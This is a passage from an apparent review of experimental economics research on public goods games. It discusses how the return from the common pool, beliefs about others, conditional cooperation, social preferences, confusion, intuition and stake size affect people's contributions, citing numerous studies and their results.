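For Maria, this is 0.44 × 6 + 0.55 × 10 − 0.3, or about 7.8 tokens. So people were more willing to match others in actual play than their tables implied, particularly in the first five rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have been trying to encourage cooperation among the people they would meet later. In the last five rounds, the table had more weight and the belief had less.

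Students filled in the table before the ten rounds in half of the sessions and afterwards in the other half. Neither the tables nor the contributions differed reliably between the two orders. Filling in a table therefore doesn't seem to change how much people give at a return of 0.4, but it might still change how they respond to a different return.

### Why contributions decline

The same measurements help explain why contributions fall from round to round. After each round, participants moved their beliefs part of the way towards what they had just seen others contribute. A new belief was about 0.42 times the others' last contribution plus 0.57 times the person's previous belief, plus a small constant. If Maria expected 10 tokens and the others gave 6, she would expect about 8.3 next time and give about 6.4 tokens instead of 7.8. The people who then played with Maria would see her smaller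 contribution and lower their own beliefs.

Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to find out which part of this process causes the decline. When every simulated player contributed exactly what they believed others would, contributions stayed near the starting level of 8 tokens, even with realistic updating of beliefs. When the players followed the participants' real contribution tables, contributions declined at about the observed rate. Beliefs fell because others gave a little less than expected, not because people became pessimistic on their own.

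Free riders speed up the decline, but contributions would fall even without them. The average table in this experiment was close to 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others gave. If everyone followed it and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, and approach 1.7. The real decline was slower because people adjusted their beliefs gradually and gave more than their tables predicted.

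Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) dispute this account in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, attributing more of the decline to people learning what earns them the most. Weimann and colleagues point out that Fischbacher and Gächter's model takes first-round beliefs and contributions as given. Even if the model is right, then, it doesn't explain contributions in a single-decision game, which has only a first round.

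### An effect on both beliefs and contributions

Gächter and Marino Fages used the table to test whether a higher return changes people's willingness to match others or only their beliefs. Their first study had 936 participants and their second had 1,200, all recruited through Prolific. Each person faced one group size and one return. In the first phase they made an unconditional contribution and filled in a contribution table. In the second phase they made one ordinary contribution from an endowment of 10 tokens and stated their belief about the others.

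The original procedure selects only one member's table to count, so in large groups each person's table is almost hypothetical. Half of the participants therefore used a new procedure in which each person's table had a 50% chance of counting. The next table shows the second-phase results for both procedures combined, as percentages of the endowment.

| Study | Group size | m | B | Average belief | Average contribution |
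|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 8 | 46% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.8 | 32 | 44% | 49% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 8 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 38% | 36% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 41% | 41% |

In groups of three, doubling the return raised contributions by 10 points in Study 1 and 9 in Study 2, and raised beliefs by 6 and 9 points. These increases appeared in both studies, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In the larger groups the increases were smaller and less certain. The groups of nine are the most interesting of these because their B is already above 5 at the lower return. Their beliefs rose by less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

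The distribution of types hardly changed. In Study 1, about 81% of people were conditional cooperators and 5% were free riders, with similar shares at both returns. Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that the return affects cooperation by changing what people expect from others, while their willingness to match others stays the same.

That is a little too strong, because a person can remain a conditional cooperator while raising every entry in the table. With the original procedure, the average entry in groups of three rose by about half a token at the higher return in both studies, but with the new procedure it didn't rise. The reason for this difference is unclear, but half a token is a lot when contributions rose by only one token.

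Beliefs and tables together also left part of the effect unexplained. In Study 1, the higher return increased contributions by about 0.8 of a token, averaged over both group sizes. Among people with the same belief and the same predicted contribution, those facing the higher return still gave 0.2 to 0.4 of a token more, depending on the procedure. These estimates are imprecise and the true difference could be zero, but some people may respond to the return directly.

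### What beliefs can and cannot explain

In Study 1 by Struwe and colleagues, people who expected the others to give one unit more gave between 0.63 and 1.03 units more themselves, depending on the sample. This relationship was equally strong at both returns. Expectations did not rise with the return, so the table method would predict no rise in contributions, and there was none. The two teams therefore agree on how beliefs and contributions are related but disagree about whether a higher return raises beliefs.

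The correlation doesn't prove that beliefs cause contributions. Someone may first decide to give 80 units and then assume that others think the same way. Contribution tables provide better evidence, because the experimenter sets the others' average and the person responds to it. They show that what others give matters to most people, but not that the beliefs people state in an ordinary game have an equally large effect.

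It is also unclear why a higher return would lead people to expect more from others. If everyone would fill in the same contribution table at m = 0.4 and m = 0.8, and everyone knows this, nobody has a reason to expect higher contributions at 0.8. Wolff (2025) used people's tables to calculate equilibria, which are combinations of contributions in which each person gives the amount listed in their table for what the others give. These equilibria predicted average behaviour in one-shot games fairly well. If the tables don't depend on the return, the equilibria don't either, so contributions should stay roughly the same, as Struwe and colleagues found.

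People will expect others to give more only if they think at least some of them care about the return. They could be right, if a minority responds to the return directly and conditional cooperators anticipate this. They could also be wrong and still give more, because each expects the others to. In both cases, people must consider how the return looks to someone else, which some experimental procedures may encourage more than others.

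### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Gächter and Marino Fages knew of the null result from an earlier version of the research by Struwe and colleagues. They thought differences in procedure probably explained the disagreement, since both teams had used Prolific. Chance could also account for some of it. The increase of 10 points in groups of three is clearly different from the change of −0.7 with equal endowments, but not from the increase of 4.7 with the halved endowment. The two teams also used groups of different sizes, and one started B at 1.3 while the other started it at 2. In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, a B of 2 was already past the steepest part of the curve.

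A lower starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments differ most at the high return. The next table adds first-round results from two repeated experiments, one by Nosenzo and colleagues with fixed groups and one by van den Berg and colleagues with changing groups.

| Design | Group size | Low m | Contribution | High m | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of ten rounds, same group | 4 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.75 | 74% |
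| First of ten rounds, changing groups | 3 | 0.367 | 38% | 0.833 | 68% |
| One decision after a contribution table, Study 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.8 | 50% |
| One decision after a contribution table, Study 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 38% | 0.8 | 47% |
| One decision without a table | 4 | 0.4 | 40–50% | 0.8 | 40–50% |

At the low return, people gave about 40% in nearly every design. At the high return, they gave around 70% when they knew more rounds would follow and no more than about 50% when they didn't.

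This pattern supports the idea that people give more at a high return partly to encourage later cooperation, which Struwe and colleagues propose as one reason for their own result. To recover the cost of giving one unit, a person needs the others to give a total of 1.5 more units later at m = 0.4, but only 0.25 at m = 0.8, so encouraging others is much cheaper at the higher return. The motive should be weaker when groups change every round, although some people in the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues would meet again.

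People can respond even without repetition. Gächter and Marino Fages found a response when people contributed only once, and Charness and colleagues found that cooperation rose with the payoff from mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once.

Before contributing, participants in Gächter and Marino Fages's study had considered how they would respond to every possible average contribution. Struwe and colleagues think this may have influenced how much they then contributed. Most participants in Struwe and colleagues' own study also had to guess the average before contributing, but a single guess requires less thought than deciding how to respond to every possible average.

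The first phase may have changed people's incentives as well as making them think. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish person might make a positive unconditional contribution if they expect the person whose table counts to respond to it. Take a group of three in which that person matches the average of the other two. If one of those two gives 2 more tokens, the average rises by 1, the table adds 1 token, and the pool grows by 3. The giver gets back 2.4 tokens for the 2 they gave at m = 0.8, but only 1.2 at m = 0.4. Giving in the first phase could therefore be profitable only at the high return. This was no longer true in the second phase, but participants may have carried over some of their optimism about how others would behave.

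Reflection can't explain the repeated experiments, whose participants had not filled in a table and nevertheless responded more strongly.

A return of 0.8 may seem unremarkable to someone who has never seen 0.4. According to Struwe and colleagues, experiments that showed the same people both returns, in groups of three, found differences of about 20 points. That is twice the difference Gächter and Marino Fages found between people who each saw only one return, which suggests that comparing returns strengthens the response. The experiments that showed both returns also had several rounds, however, so comparison may not explain the whole gap. Nor does it explain why the two single-decision experiments disagree, because nobody in either of them saw more than one return.

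Most single-decision Prisoner's Dilemmas offer only full cooperation or defection, but Struwe and colleagues let people give any whole number of units. They cite earlier evidence that the number of options affects how much people cooperate. When people can choose how much to give, someone who is unsure can pick an amount near the middle of the range, whatever the return, and a small increase in their willingness to give may lead them to give only slightly more. With two options, the same increase may switch them from defection to full cooperation.

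But people do respond when they choose on a scale, as they did in Gächter and Marino Fages's study and in the transfer game of Capraro and colleagues. In the transfer game, each person made one decision, without a table or later rounds, and the average transfer rose by about 19% of the endowment as B went from 2 to 10. In the public goods game in Study 1 by Struwe and colleagues, raising B from 2 to 12 had little or no effect. The increases in B were similar, but the partner's gain from each unit rose fivefold in the transfer game, while the others' total gain only doubled in the public goods game, where the rest of the increase in B came from a lower cost of giving. The weaker response in the public goods game would make sense if people making single decisions focus more on how much others gain than on what giving costs them.

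### An experiment to separate the explanations

No existing comparison changes one of these features at a time. A single experiment could do so by keeping the group size, recruitment and endowment constant and assigning everyone at random to m = 0.4 or m = 0.8. Researchers would assign each feature independently, so that every combination occurred. Half of the participants would first fill in a contribution table, half would be told that nine more rounds were to follow, half would read that other groups had the other return, and half could give only all or nothing instead of any amount. The researchers would use only the first contribution from participants who were told about more rounds.

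The important result would be how much each feature changes the gap between the two returns. If repetition is responsible, the gap should be larger among people who expect more rounds. If reflection is responsible, it should be larger after the table. Another group with an unpaid table would show whether thinking alone is enough. Asking people, after they contribute, what they expect others to contribute would show whether the feature that widens the gap also raises those expectations.

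Such an experiment needs many participants, because it measures a difference between differences. Struwe and colleagues planned their sample using earlier data in which contributions had a standard deviation of 31 points. With that much variation, an experiment with about 1,230 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a feature that widens the gap by 10 points. The same people could be used to test all four features, so the whole experiment would need little more than half as many participants as Struwe and colleagues recruited for their two studies.

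## Motives and misunderstandings behind cooperation

People who give money to an anonymous stranger may want to help, may dislike ending up richer than the stranger, or may expect a gift and want to return it. They may also have misunderstood the game. Each explanation implies a different response to the multiplier, so experiments that vary the payoffs can help tell them apart.

### Altruism and warm glow

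An altruist gains by giving when a, the weight they put on each other person's money, exceeds 1/B. In a group of four, this threshold falls from 0.5 at m = 0.4 to 0.083 at m = 0.8, so more altruists should give when the return is higher. More should also give in the transfer game when k is larger.

Goeree and colleagues estimated a for 32 students, who each divided 25 tokens in ten public goods games without seeing any results. The typical student would give up about 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Individual estimates ranged from −0.5, for a student who seemed to prefer that others earned less, to 0.45. No student reached 0.5, the threshold for giving both in a group of four at m = 0.4 and in the transfer game at k = 2, so altruism alone would lead none of them to give in either game. At m = 0.8, it would lead about two thirds of them to give everything.

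Real behaviour changes much less abruptly. Capraro and colleagues' participants sent only about 19% more of their endowment at k = 10 than at k = 2. Simple altruism also doesn't explain why most people give more when others do, since in a linear game other people's contributions change neither the cost nor the benefit of a gift.

Some people may enjoy giving regardless of what it achieves, a motive economists call "warm glow". If giving a unit is worth g to the giver, giving is worthwhile when g exceeds its net cost. In the transfer game that cost is 1 at every k, so warm glow predicts that giving won't change with k. In the public goods game the cost is 1 − m, so warm glow predicts more giving at a higher return, but only because giving costs less. Goeree and colleagues found that students also gave more when others gained more from it, which warm glow can't explain. Adding warm glow to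 their model of altruism barely improved the fit.

### Dislike of unequal outcomes

People may instead care about how their earnings compare with other people's. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed a formula for two players. A person's satisfaction equals their own money, minus α for each unit they are behind the other person or β for each unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β, and that β is between 0 and 1.

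In the transfer game with e = 10 and k = 2, you each have 20 if you both transfer, so your satisfaction is 20. If your partner transfers but you keep your money, you have 30 and your partner has nothing, so your satisfaction is 30 − 30β. Transferring is therefore at least as good as keeping if β is one third or more. For any multiplier k, this threshold is 1/(k + 1), which falls to about 0.09 at k = 10.

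If your partner keeps their money, you do better by keeping yours, which leaves you both with 10. If you transferred it, you would have nothing and your partner would have 30, so you would lose money and also end up far behind. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium at every multiplier, no matter how much both players dislike inequality.

So a person with these preferences gives only if they are confident enough that the partner will give too. The probability they need is

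(1 + α(k + 1)) / ((α + β)(k + 1)).

Someone with α = 1 (dislike of being behind) and β = 0.6 (dislike of being ahead) will give only if they think the other player is at least 83% likely to give when the multiplier k is 2, or 68% when k is 10. No multiplier can bring this threshold below α/(α + β), which is 62.5% for this person and at least one half for anyone who minds being behind at least as much as being ahead. A larger k makes mutual giving more attractive, but it also leaves a lone giver further behind. If many people feel this way and expect little from strangers, raising the multiplier will do little for cooperation.

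In the public goods game, a member who keeps one unit while everyone else gives everything gains 1 − m and ends up one unit ahead of each other member. They will give everything too only if β is at least 1 − m. The next table compares this threshold with those for altruism and warm glow.

| Smallest value at which giving pays | Transfer game, k = 2 | Transfer game, k = 10 | Group of four, m = 0.4 | Group of four, m = 0.8 |
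|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (a) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Warm glow (g) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dislike of being ahead (β), if everyone else gives | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Fehr and Schmidt prove that people whose β is below 1 − m give nothing, whatever the others do. In a group of four at m = 0.4, one such person is enough to make zero contributions the only equilibrium. At m = 0.8, two such people are always enough, and one may be enough. Drawing on bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. With those shares, zero contributions are the only equilibrium in 97% of randomly formed groups at m = 0.4, but possibly in as few as 35% at m = 0.8.

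"A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation" compares its theory with the final rounds of repeated experiments, when giving can no longer influence later rounds. Of 1,042 people, 73% gave nothing in the last round. In Isaac and Walker's data, the share was 83% at m = 0.3 and 57% at m = 0.75, a difference in the direction the theory predicts.

Group size is harder for the theory to explain, because the threshold 1 − m doesn't depend on the number of players. Barcelo and Capraro point out that this conflicts with their public goods experiment, in which groups of 40 gave more than groups of four at the same m. The theory does better in their n-person Prisoner's Dilemma, where the total benefit of cooperating is fixed. The required β there rises from 0.25 in a pair to 0.77 in a group of eleven, and cooperation was lower in the larger groups. Altruism correctly predicts more giving in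 larger public goods groups, where B is higher, but wrongly predicts no change in the n-person Prisoner's Dilemma, where B stays at 3. Barcelo and Capraro note that a model with both motives, proposed by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, fits both results.

Other evidence is mixed too. When Goeree and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to their students' choices, the estimate of α was negative, meaning students liked others to be ahead of them. By contrast, Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic public goods experiments and found support for a dislike of inequality, but little for altruism, warm glow or reciprocity.

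### Reciprocity and thinking as a team

A person who dislikes inequality responds to the outcome, while a reciprocator responds to the partner's intentions. In Rabin's 1993 model, people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are hostile. The model measures kindness by comparing what you give the other person with the most and the least you could have given them.

In Rabin's model, transferring in the all-or-nothing transfer game is equally kind at k = 2 and k = 10, because it is the kindest choice available in both cases. It also costs e in both, so the model predicts that k has no effect on whether a reciprocator matches a partner's gift. A version that measured kindness in money received would predict an effect. A larger endowment should make matching less likely, because it raises the cost of being kind without making the choice any kinder. In a two-person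 public goods game, a higher m lowers the cost of returning a kindness, so the model predicts more matching. As Fehr and Schmidt point out, the model covers only two-person games, so it can't be applied directly to larger groups.

Capraro's "cooperative equilibrium" quantifies the team reasoning with which Barcelo and Capraro explained their group-size results. With e = 10 and k = 3, a player gains 10 by leaving the team but loses 20 if the partner leaves too. The model sets the chance that the partner leaves at 10/(10 + 20), or one third. Staying in the team is then worth two thirds of 30, or 20, which is more than the 10 each player gets if both keep their money. In equilibrium, the players transfer half the time, just often enough for each to expect 20.

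For any k of at least 2, the predicted probability of transferring is (k − 2)/(k − 1).

| k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of transferring | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 89% |

The model has no adjustable parameters, so it makes a definite prediction about the effect of the multiplier k. Most of the increase in transfers should come between k = 2 and k = 4. Transfers do rise with k, but by only about a fifth of the predicted 89 points over the whole range, and people still give at k = 2.

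### Cheap and expensive mistakes

Giving may also rise with the return, m, because players lose less when they contribute by mistake. A player who contributes one unit by mistake loses 0.6 units at m = 0.4 but only 0.2 at m = 0.8, and these mistaken contributions look like generosity.

Goeree and colleagues could examine this because they set the giver's return and the others' return separately. The next table lists their ten games in order of B.

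| Group size | Return to giver (cents) | Return to each other member (cents) | Net cost (cents) | Others' total gain (cents) | B | Average tokens given, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 11.7 |
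| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 14.3 |

In groups of four, average contributions rose from 4.9 to 10.6 tokens when m rose from 0.4 to 0.8, which raised the return to the giver and to each other member from 2 to 4 cents. Raising only the giver's return, which lowers the cost of giving and leaves the others' total gain at 6 cents, had about the same effect, with an average of 10.7. Also raising the others' return from 2 to 4 cents did not increase contributions further. But the benefit to others does matter when it changes enough, since tripling it while the cost stayed at 3 cents raised contributions from 4.9 to 10.5.

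B summarises these results fairly well. The three games with a B of 6 have similar averages, although giving a token costs three times as much in one of them. However, B does not reflect how many people share the benefit. In all three pairs of games with the same cost and total gain, students gave more when one person received the whole gain than when three people shared it.

Goeree and colleagues combined altruism with error in a "logit" model, in which people are more likely to make the choices they value more. The chance of a choice is proportional to exp(U/μ), where U is its value to the person in cents and μ measures how error-prone people are. They estimated μ at 19 cents. At that value, a completely selfish player would give an average of 5.4 tokens at a return of m = 0.4 and 9.6 at m = 0.8. The real averages were 4.9 and 10.6, so error alone could produce most of the response to the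 return.

A selfish player's mistakes couldn't produce the rest of the table, because they don't depend on what others gain. The same player would give 5.4 tokens whether the others received 2 cents each or 6. The students' response to cost doesn't prove error either, since a lower cost also raises B, which leads more altruists to give.

Error also can't explain the response to k in the transfer game, where the cost of a gift never changes. In the single-decision experiment by Struwe and colleagues, cheaper giving didn't clearly raise contributions. Goeree and colleagues' students saw all ten games on one handout and could revise their answers, so the differences in cost were easier to notice.

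### Separating kindness from confusion

Some people may give because they haven't realised that they would earn more by keeping the money. In the standard game, this mistake looks the same as deliberate cooperation, because the selfish choice is to give nothing and any error means giving something.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure confusion by removing the reasons to be kind. Forty students played each of three versions of the game for ten rounds, in groups of five that changed every round, with m = 0.5. "Regular" was the ordinary game. In "Rank", students were paid by how their earnings ranked within the group, from $0.95 for the highest to $0.65 for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best strategy, but the group's total pay was fixed, so cooperating could no longer benefit everyone. In "RegRank", students saw their rank but received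 their ordinary earnings.

| Version | Given in first round | Given in last round | Given in all rounds | People who gave something, average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 56% | 27% | 44% | 72% |
| RegRank | 46% | 9% | 23% | 57% |
| Rank | 33% | 5% | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni treated anyone who gave in Rank as confused and the extra givers in RegRank as kind. The remaining givers in Regular could be either. On average, this classified 33% of givers as confused and 43% as kind, and left 23% unclassified. Confusion accounted for 81% of givers in the first round but only 14% in the last. The first-round figure is more relevant to single-decision games, where nobody can learn from earlier rounds.

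These shares are based on numbers of people, not amounts of money. Almost half of the tokens given in Regular are in the undecided category, because showing people their rank halved contributions. The design also tends to overstate confusion, because paying by rank complicates the rules and generous people are classified as confused. For example, one student in Rank worked out the best strategy, followed it for five rounds, and then gave away every token to "give others a chance".

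A simpler way to rule out kindness is to replace the other players with computers. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared 32 students who each played with three computer players with 20 who played in ordinary groups of four, all at m = 0.5. The students with computer partners knew that nobody else would benefit from their contributions and that the computers would not react to them. Before each decision, they also saw how much the computers would give. These students still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban therefore attribute 54% of the contributions in the human groups to confusion (28.6/52.8).

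The remaining 46% may not be kindness, because the human groups stayed together for ten rounds and some students may have given to encourage the others. There were also only five of these groups, and their contributions fell unusually little, from 62% to 51%. Contributions in the games with computer partners fell from 46% to 14%. Houser and Kurzban conclude that declining confusion can explain the whole decline in the ordinary game. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment also called *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, kept participants confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning while confused accounted for 41% of the change in contributions over time in the standard game, and Bayer and colleagues consider this a lower bound for the influence of confusion.

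Cox, Karam and Murphy (2017), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, tested whether kindness explains cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, with payoffs of £7, £5, £1 and £0. Of 44 students who played with another person, 12 cooperated (27%). Of 49 who played against a past participant's recorded choice, with nobody else receiving money, 11 cooperated (22%). The difference is small, but the sample was too, and the margin of error runs from about 13 points less cooperation with another person to 22 points more, so kindness could still account for most of the cooperation.

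The same students also made choices in two games with a lower temptation payoff (T). When T fell from £7 to £5 and then £3, cooperation rose from 27% to 50% and 80% with a human partner, and from 22% to 45% and 78% without one. People can evidently respond to payoffs in much the same way when there is nobody to be kind to. However, the games with a T of £5 and £3 aren't strict social dilemmas, because a selfish player who expects cooperation loses nothing by cooperating. The experiment didn't vary the multiplier.

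### Conditional cooperation without anyone to help

The main evidence that many people are conditional cooperators comes from contribution tables. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people divided into the same types when they played with computers. Roughly half still looked like conditional cooperators, although nobody gained from their contributions. These apparent conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

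One objection is that people who play with computers may wonder who gets the money. Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, avoided this by using only human players. In groups of four, 191 students in Prague filled in four contribution tables at m = 0.75. The tables differed in what the number at the top of each column meant. Removing one possible motive at a time gave the following results.

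| What the student's contribution depended on | Extra tokens given per token of the average | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| What the group's other members chose to give | 0.495 | 58% |
| The other members' contributions, copied from people outside the group | 0.492 | 56% |
| The other members' contributions, set at random by a computer | 0.440 | 53% |
| Random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | 0.322 | 41% |

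When the other members' contributions were copied from outsiders, they no longer reflected those members' intentions. This made almost no difference to how much students matched them, so reciprocity explains about 0.5% of the matching. Setting the contributions at random also removed any reason to follow what other people do, and following others explains about 10%. In the last version, a high number didn't mean that anyone had given more, so the student had no inequality to correct. The wish to correct inequality explains another 24%. The remaining 65% of the matching persisted even when the number was meaningless.

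Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this remainder to confusion and to "anchoring", the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision. Students may also have thought that the researchers expected their answers to change from column to column. The result casts doubt on the contribution table as a measure of motives, but a person who decides once, without a table, has no column of numbers to be influenced by. The result also doesn't show that people's overall level of giving is a mistake, because it concerns how they respond to others' contributions.

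### When giving pays

If people sometimes give by mistake, they may also make the opposite mistake and keep money they should give. Experimenters can test this by returning more than 1 unit to contributors for each unit they give, because selfish people and altruists should then both give everything.

In an account on PsyPost, researchers who ran a public goods game report that players made mistakes just as often when contributing was the most profitable choice, even though those mistakes hurt both themselves and their group. They argue that if every departure from the selfish choice reveals a motive, people must be both kind and spiteful, and that it is simpler to conclude that players don't care much about the effects on others. *A deflationary approach to economic games*, on Cognition and Culture, introduces work by Rolf Kümmerli and three colleagues, who suggest that people avoid extreme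 choices. Such people will seem generous when contributing nothing is most profitable, and selfish when contributing everything is.

Holding back when the return is above 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, though. A person who gives one unit at m = 1.2 gains 0.2, while everyone else gains 1.2, so the giver falls one unit behind. If the others give nothing, someone with an α above 0.2 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula would rather keep the money. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 70% of people have an α of at least 0.5. Their theory could explain some of this holding back, but only among people who expect little from the others.

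In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues, participants decide how much to put into a "black box" without knowing that they are playing a public goods game. The computer calculates their payoff as though they were in a group with players who contribute at random. Participants can learn only from the money they get back. According to PsyPost, people in an earlier black-box game behaved the same way as people who had read the instructions and knew that they were playing with each other.

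Burton-Chellew and Guérin then varied what players could see after each round. Among 616 Swiss university participants, contributions declined more when people saw their own payoffs, while seeing what others had contributed had little or no effect. Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. Payoff-based learning would also fit the faster decline that van den Berg and colleagues saw at low returns, since people then lose more on each unit they contribute and have more reason to stop.

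### Cooperation among people who understand

Other researchers reply that cooperation survives when everyone understands the payoffs. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with computer partners but let participants continue only after they had correctly answered a quiz about the incentives. By their own measure, only 2.5% of participants misunderstood the game in one study and 4% in the other. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of participants in the second study got Burton-Chellew and colleagues' comprehension question wrong, even after passing the quiz. Participants also still contributed more when the computers contributed more.

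The two sides are measuring different kinds of understanding. A person can calculate payoffs correctly from given contributions without noticing that keeping everything always earns them the most. Katuščák and Miklánek note that only one of the four standard control questions illustrates the conflict between private and group earnings. Someone who wrongly believes that matching the others is profitable won't choose at random. Struwe and colleagues cite their participants' clearly non-random contributions as evidence against confusion, but such contributions don't rule out this mistake.

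Stricter tests remove some of the confusion, but some people still cooperate. The transfer-game studies that Capraro analysed included only people who could say which choice would earn them the most, and many of them still gave. After Andreoni's experiment, all but two of the 40 students in Regular correctly identified the most profitable choice in two hypothetical situations. Yet 22 of the 40 had given something in the last round, so at least 20 gave despite knowing, by then, that it cost them money. In Fallucchi and colleagues' experiment, some people stopped matching when it would have hurt everyone, so they were not blindly following a number.

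Confusion therefore seems to explain a substantial part of giving in first rounds and contribution tables, but less of it among people who have passed a test on the selfish choice. Confused people may also respond to the multiplier, because someone who mistakes the pool for an investment has a reason to put in more at m = 0.8 than at m = 0.4. Comparing human and computer partners at several returns would show how much of the response to the multiplier depends on helping someone.

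### Habits from everyday life

People who understand an anonymous game could still cooperate out of habit. In daily life they usually meet the same people again, and a selfish act can damage their reputation, so cooperation often benefits them. According to the "social heuristics hypothesis" of David Rand and colleagues, people carry this habit into one-shot games and give by intuition, but some keep the money once they stop to think and realise that nobody can reward or punish them.

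Capraro gives the hypothesis a mathematical form. An intuitive player acts as though playing the game's everyday counterpart, which may have many rounds and different payoffs, though the payoffs are ranked in almost the same order. A deliberating player responds to the actual game. If deliberation makes people selfish, it should also make them indifferent to the multiplier, since a selfish player gives nothing whatever its value. People's response to the multiplier would then have to come from intuition. This is plausible if they have learned that a relationship is worth more when each favour brings a larger benefit, but a fixed habit, such as giving half, would produce no response.

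Researchers test the hypothesis by asking some people to decide quickly, memorise digits while they choose, or trust their feelings. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies found the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Cooperation was about 17% higher when the procedure favoured intuition, but only in games where cooperation couldn't benefit the cooperator. There was no clear difference in strategic settings, such as repeated games.

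Later evidence is less favourable. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated a time-pressure experiment and found almost no difference between hurried and delayed participants. A difference appeared only after the researchers excluded the many people who had missed the time limit. Capraro explains that such exclusions can bias the comparison, because people who need longer to decide may also differ in how generous they are. *Is intuition really cooperative?* tried to solve this problem by penalising participants who missed the limit. Participants were in groups of four, with 40 pence each and a return of m = 0.5. The results supported the hypothesis.

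A larger meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues (2020) covered 82 experiments with more than 29,000 people. It found a smaller overall effect than Rand had, and no detectable effect without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. These instructions may also suggest to people which choice the researchers regard as emotional, so the six experiments only weakly support the theory. The evidence that quick decisions are more generous is therefore doubtful. People might still have learned to cooperate from everyday life, because a habit can persist even when someone has time to think.

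## Endowments, stakes and unequal returns

Groups with the same average return from the pool can still face different decisions. One group may be playing for cents and another for a day's wages. Within a group, one member may have three times as much to give as another, or benefit more from the pool. Sometimes nobody knows the return in advance.

### Larger stakes

Paying a transfer game in euros instead of cents multiplies every payoff by the same number, which leaves the dilemma's structure unchanged. Altruists make the same choice in both versions, and so do people who dislike inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe, because the value they place on each outcome grows in proportion to the money.

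Other causes of giving do depend on the amounts. The pleasure of giving may be worth 50 cents to someone but not 50 euros. Careless mistakes also cost more when the stakes are higher. In the error model of Goeree and colleagues, a selfish player who loses 3 cents on each token contributes 5.4 of 25 tokens by mistake. With payoffs five times as large, the same player would contribute 0.8 tokens.

Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2006), in *Does Stake Size matter for Cooperation and Punishment?*, compared two levels of stakes among 120 high school students in Cape Town. Each student received 20 tokens and contributed once, in a group of four with m = 0.5. The 20 tokens were worth 30 rand (about $5) at low stakes and 150 rand (about $25) at high stakes. Casual workers in South Africa earned between 5 and 25 rand an hour at the time.

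Students gave 34.4% of their tokens at the low stakes and 32.9% at the high stakes. They then played a second game in new groups, where they could pay to reduce other members' earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Contributions were again almost the same, at 41.2% and 40.9%.

With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If contributions varied as much as in the data Struwe and colleagues used to plan their sample, the margin of error is about 11 points. Careless mistakes were probably not the main reason for giving. With the error rate that Goeree and colleagues estimated, selfish students would have given about 5% at the low stakes and almost nothing at the high stakes.

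Kocher and colleagues knew of only one earlier test, by Marwell and Ames (1980), in which people contributed less when the stakes were higher. They point out that an experimenter effect may have influenced that result.

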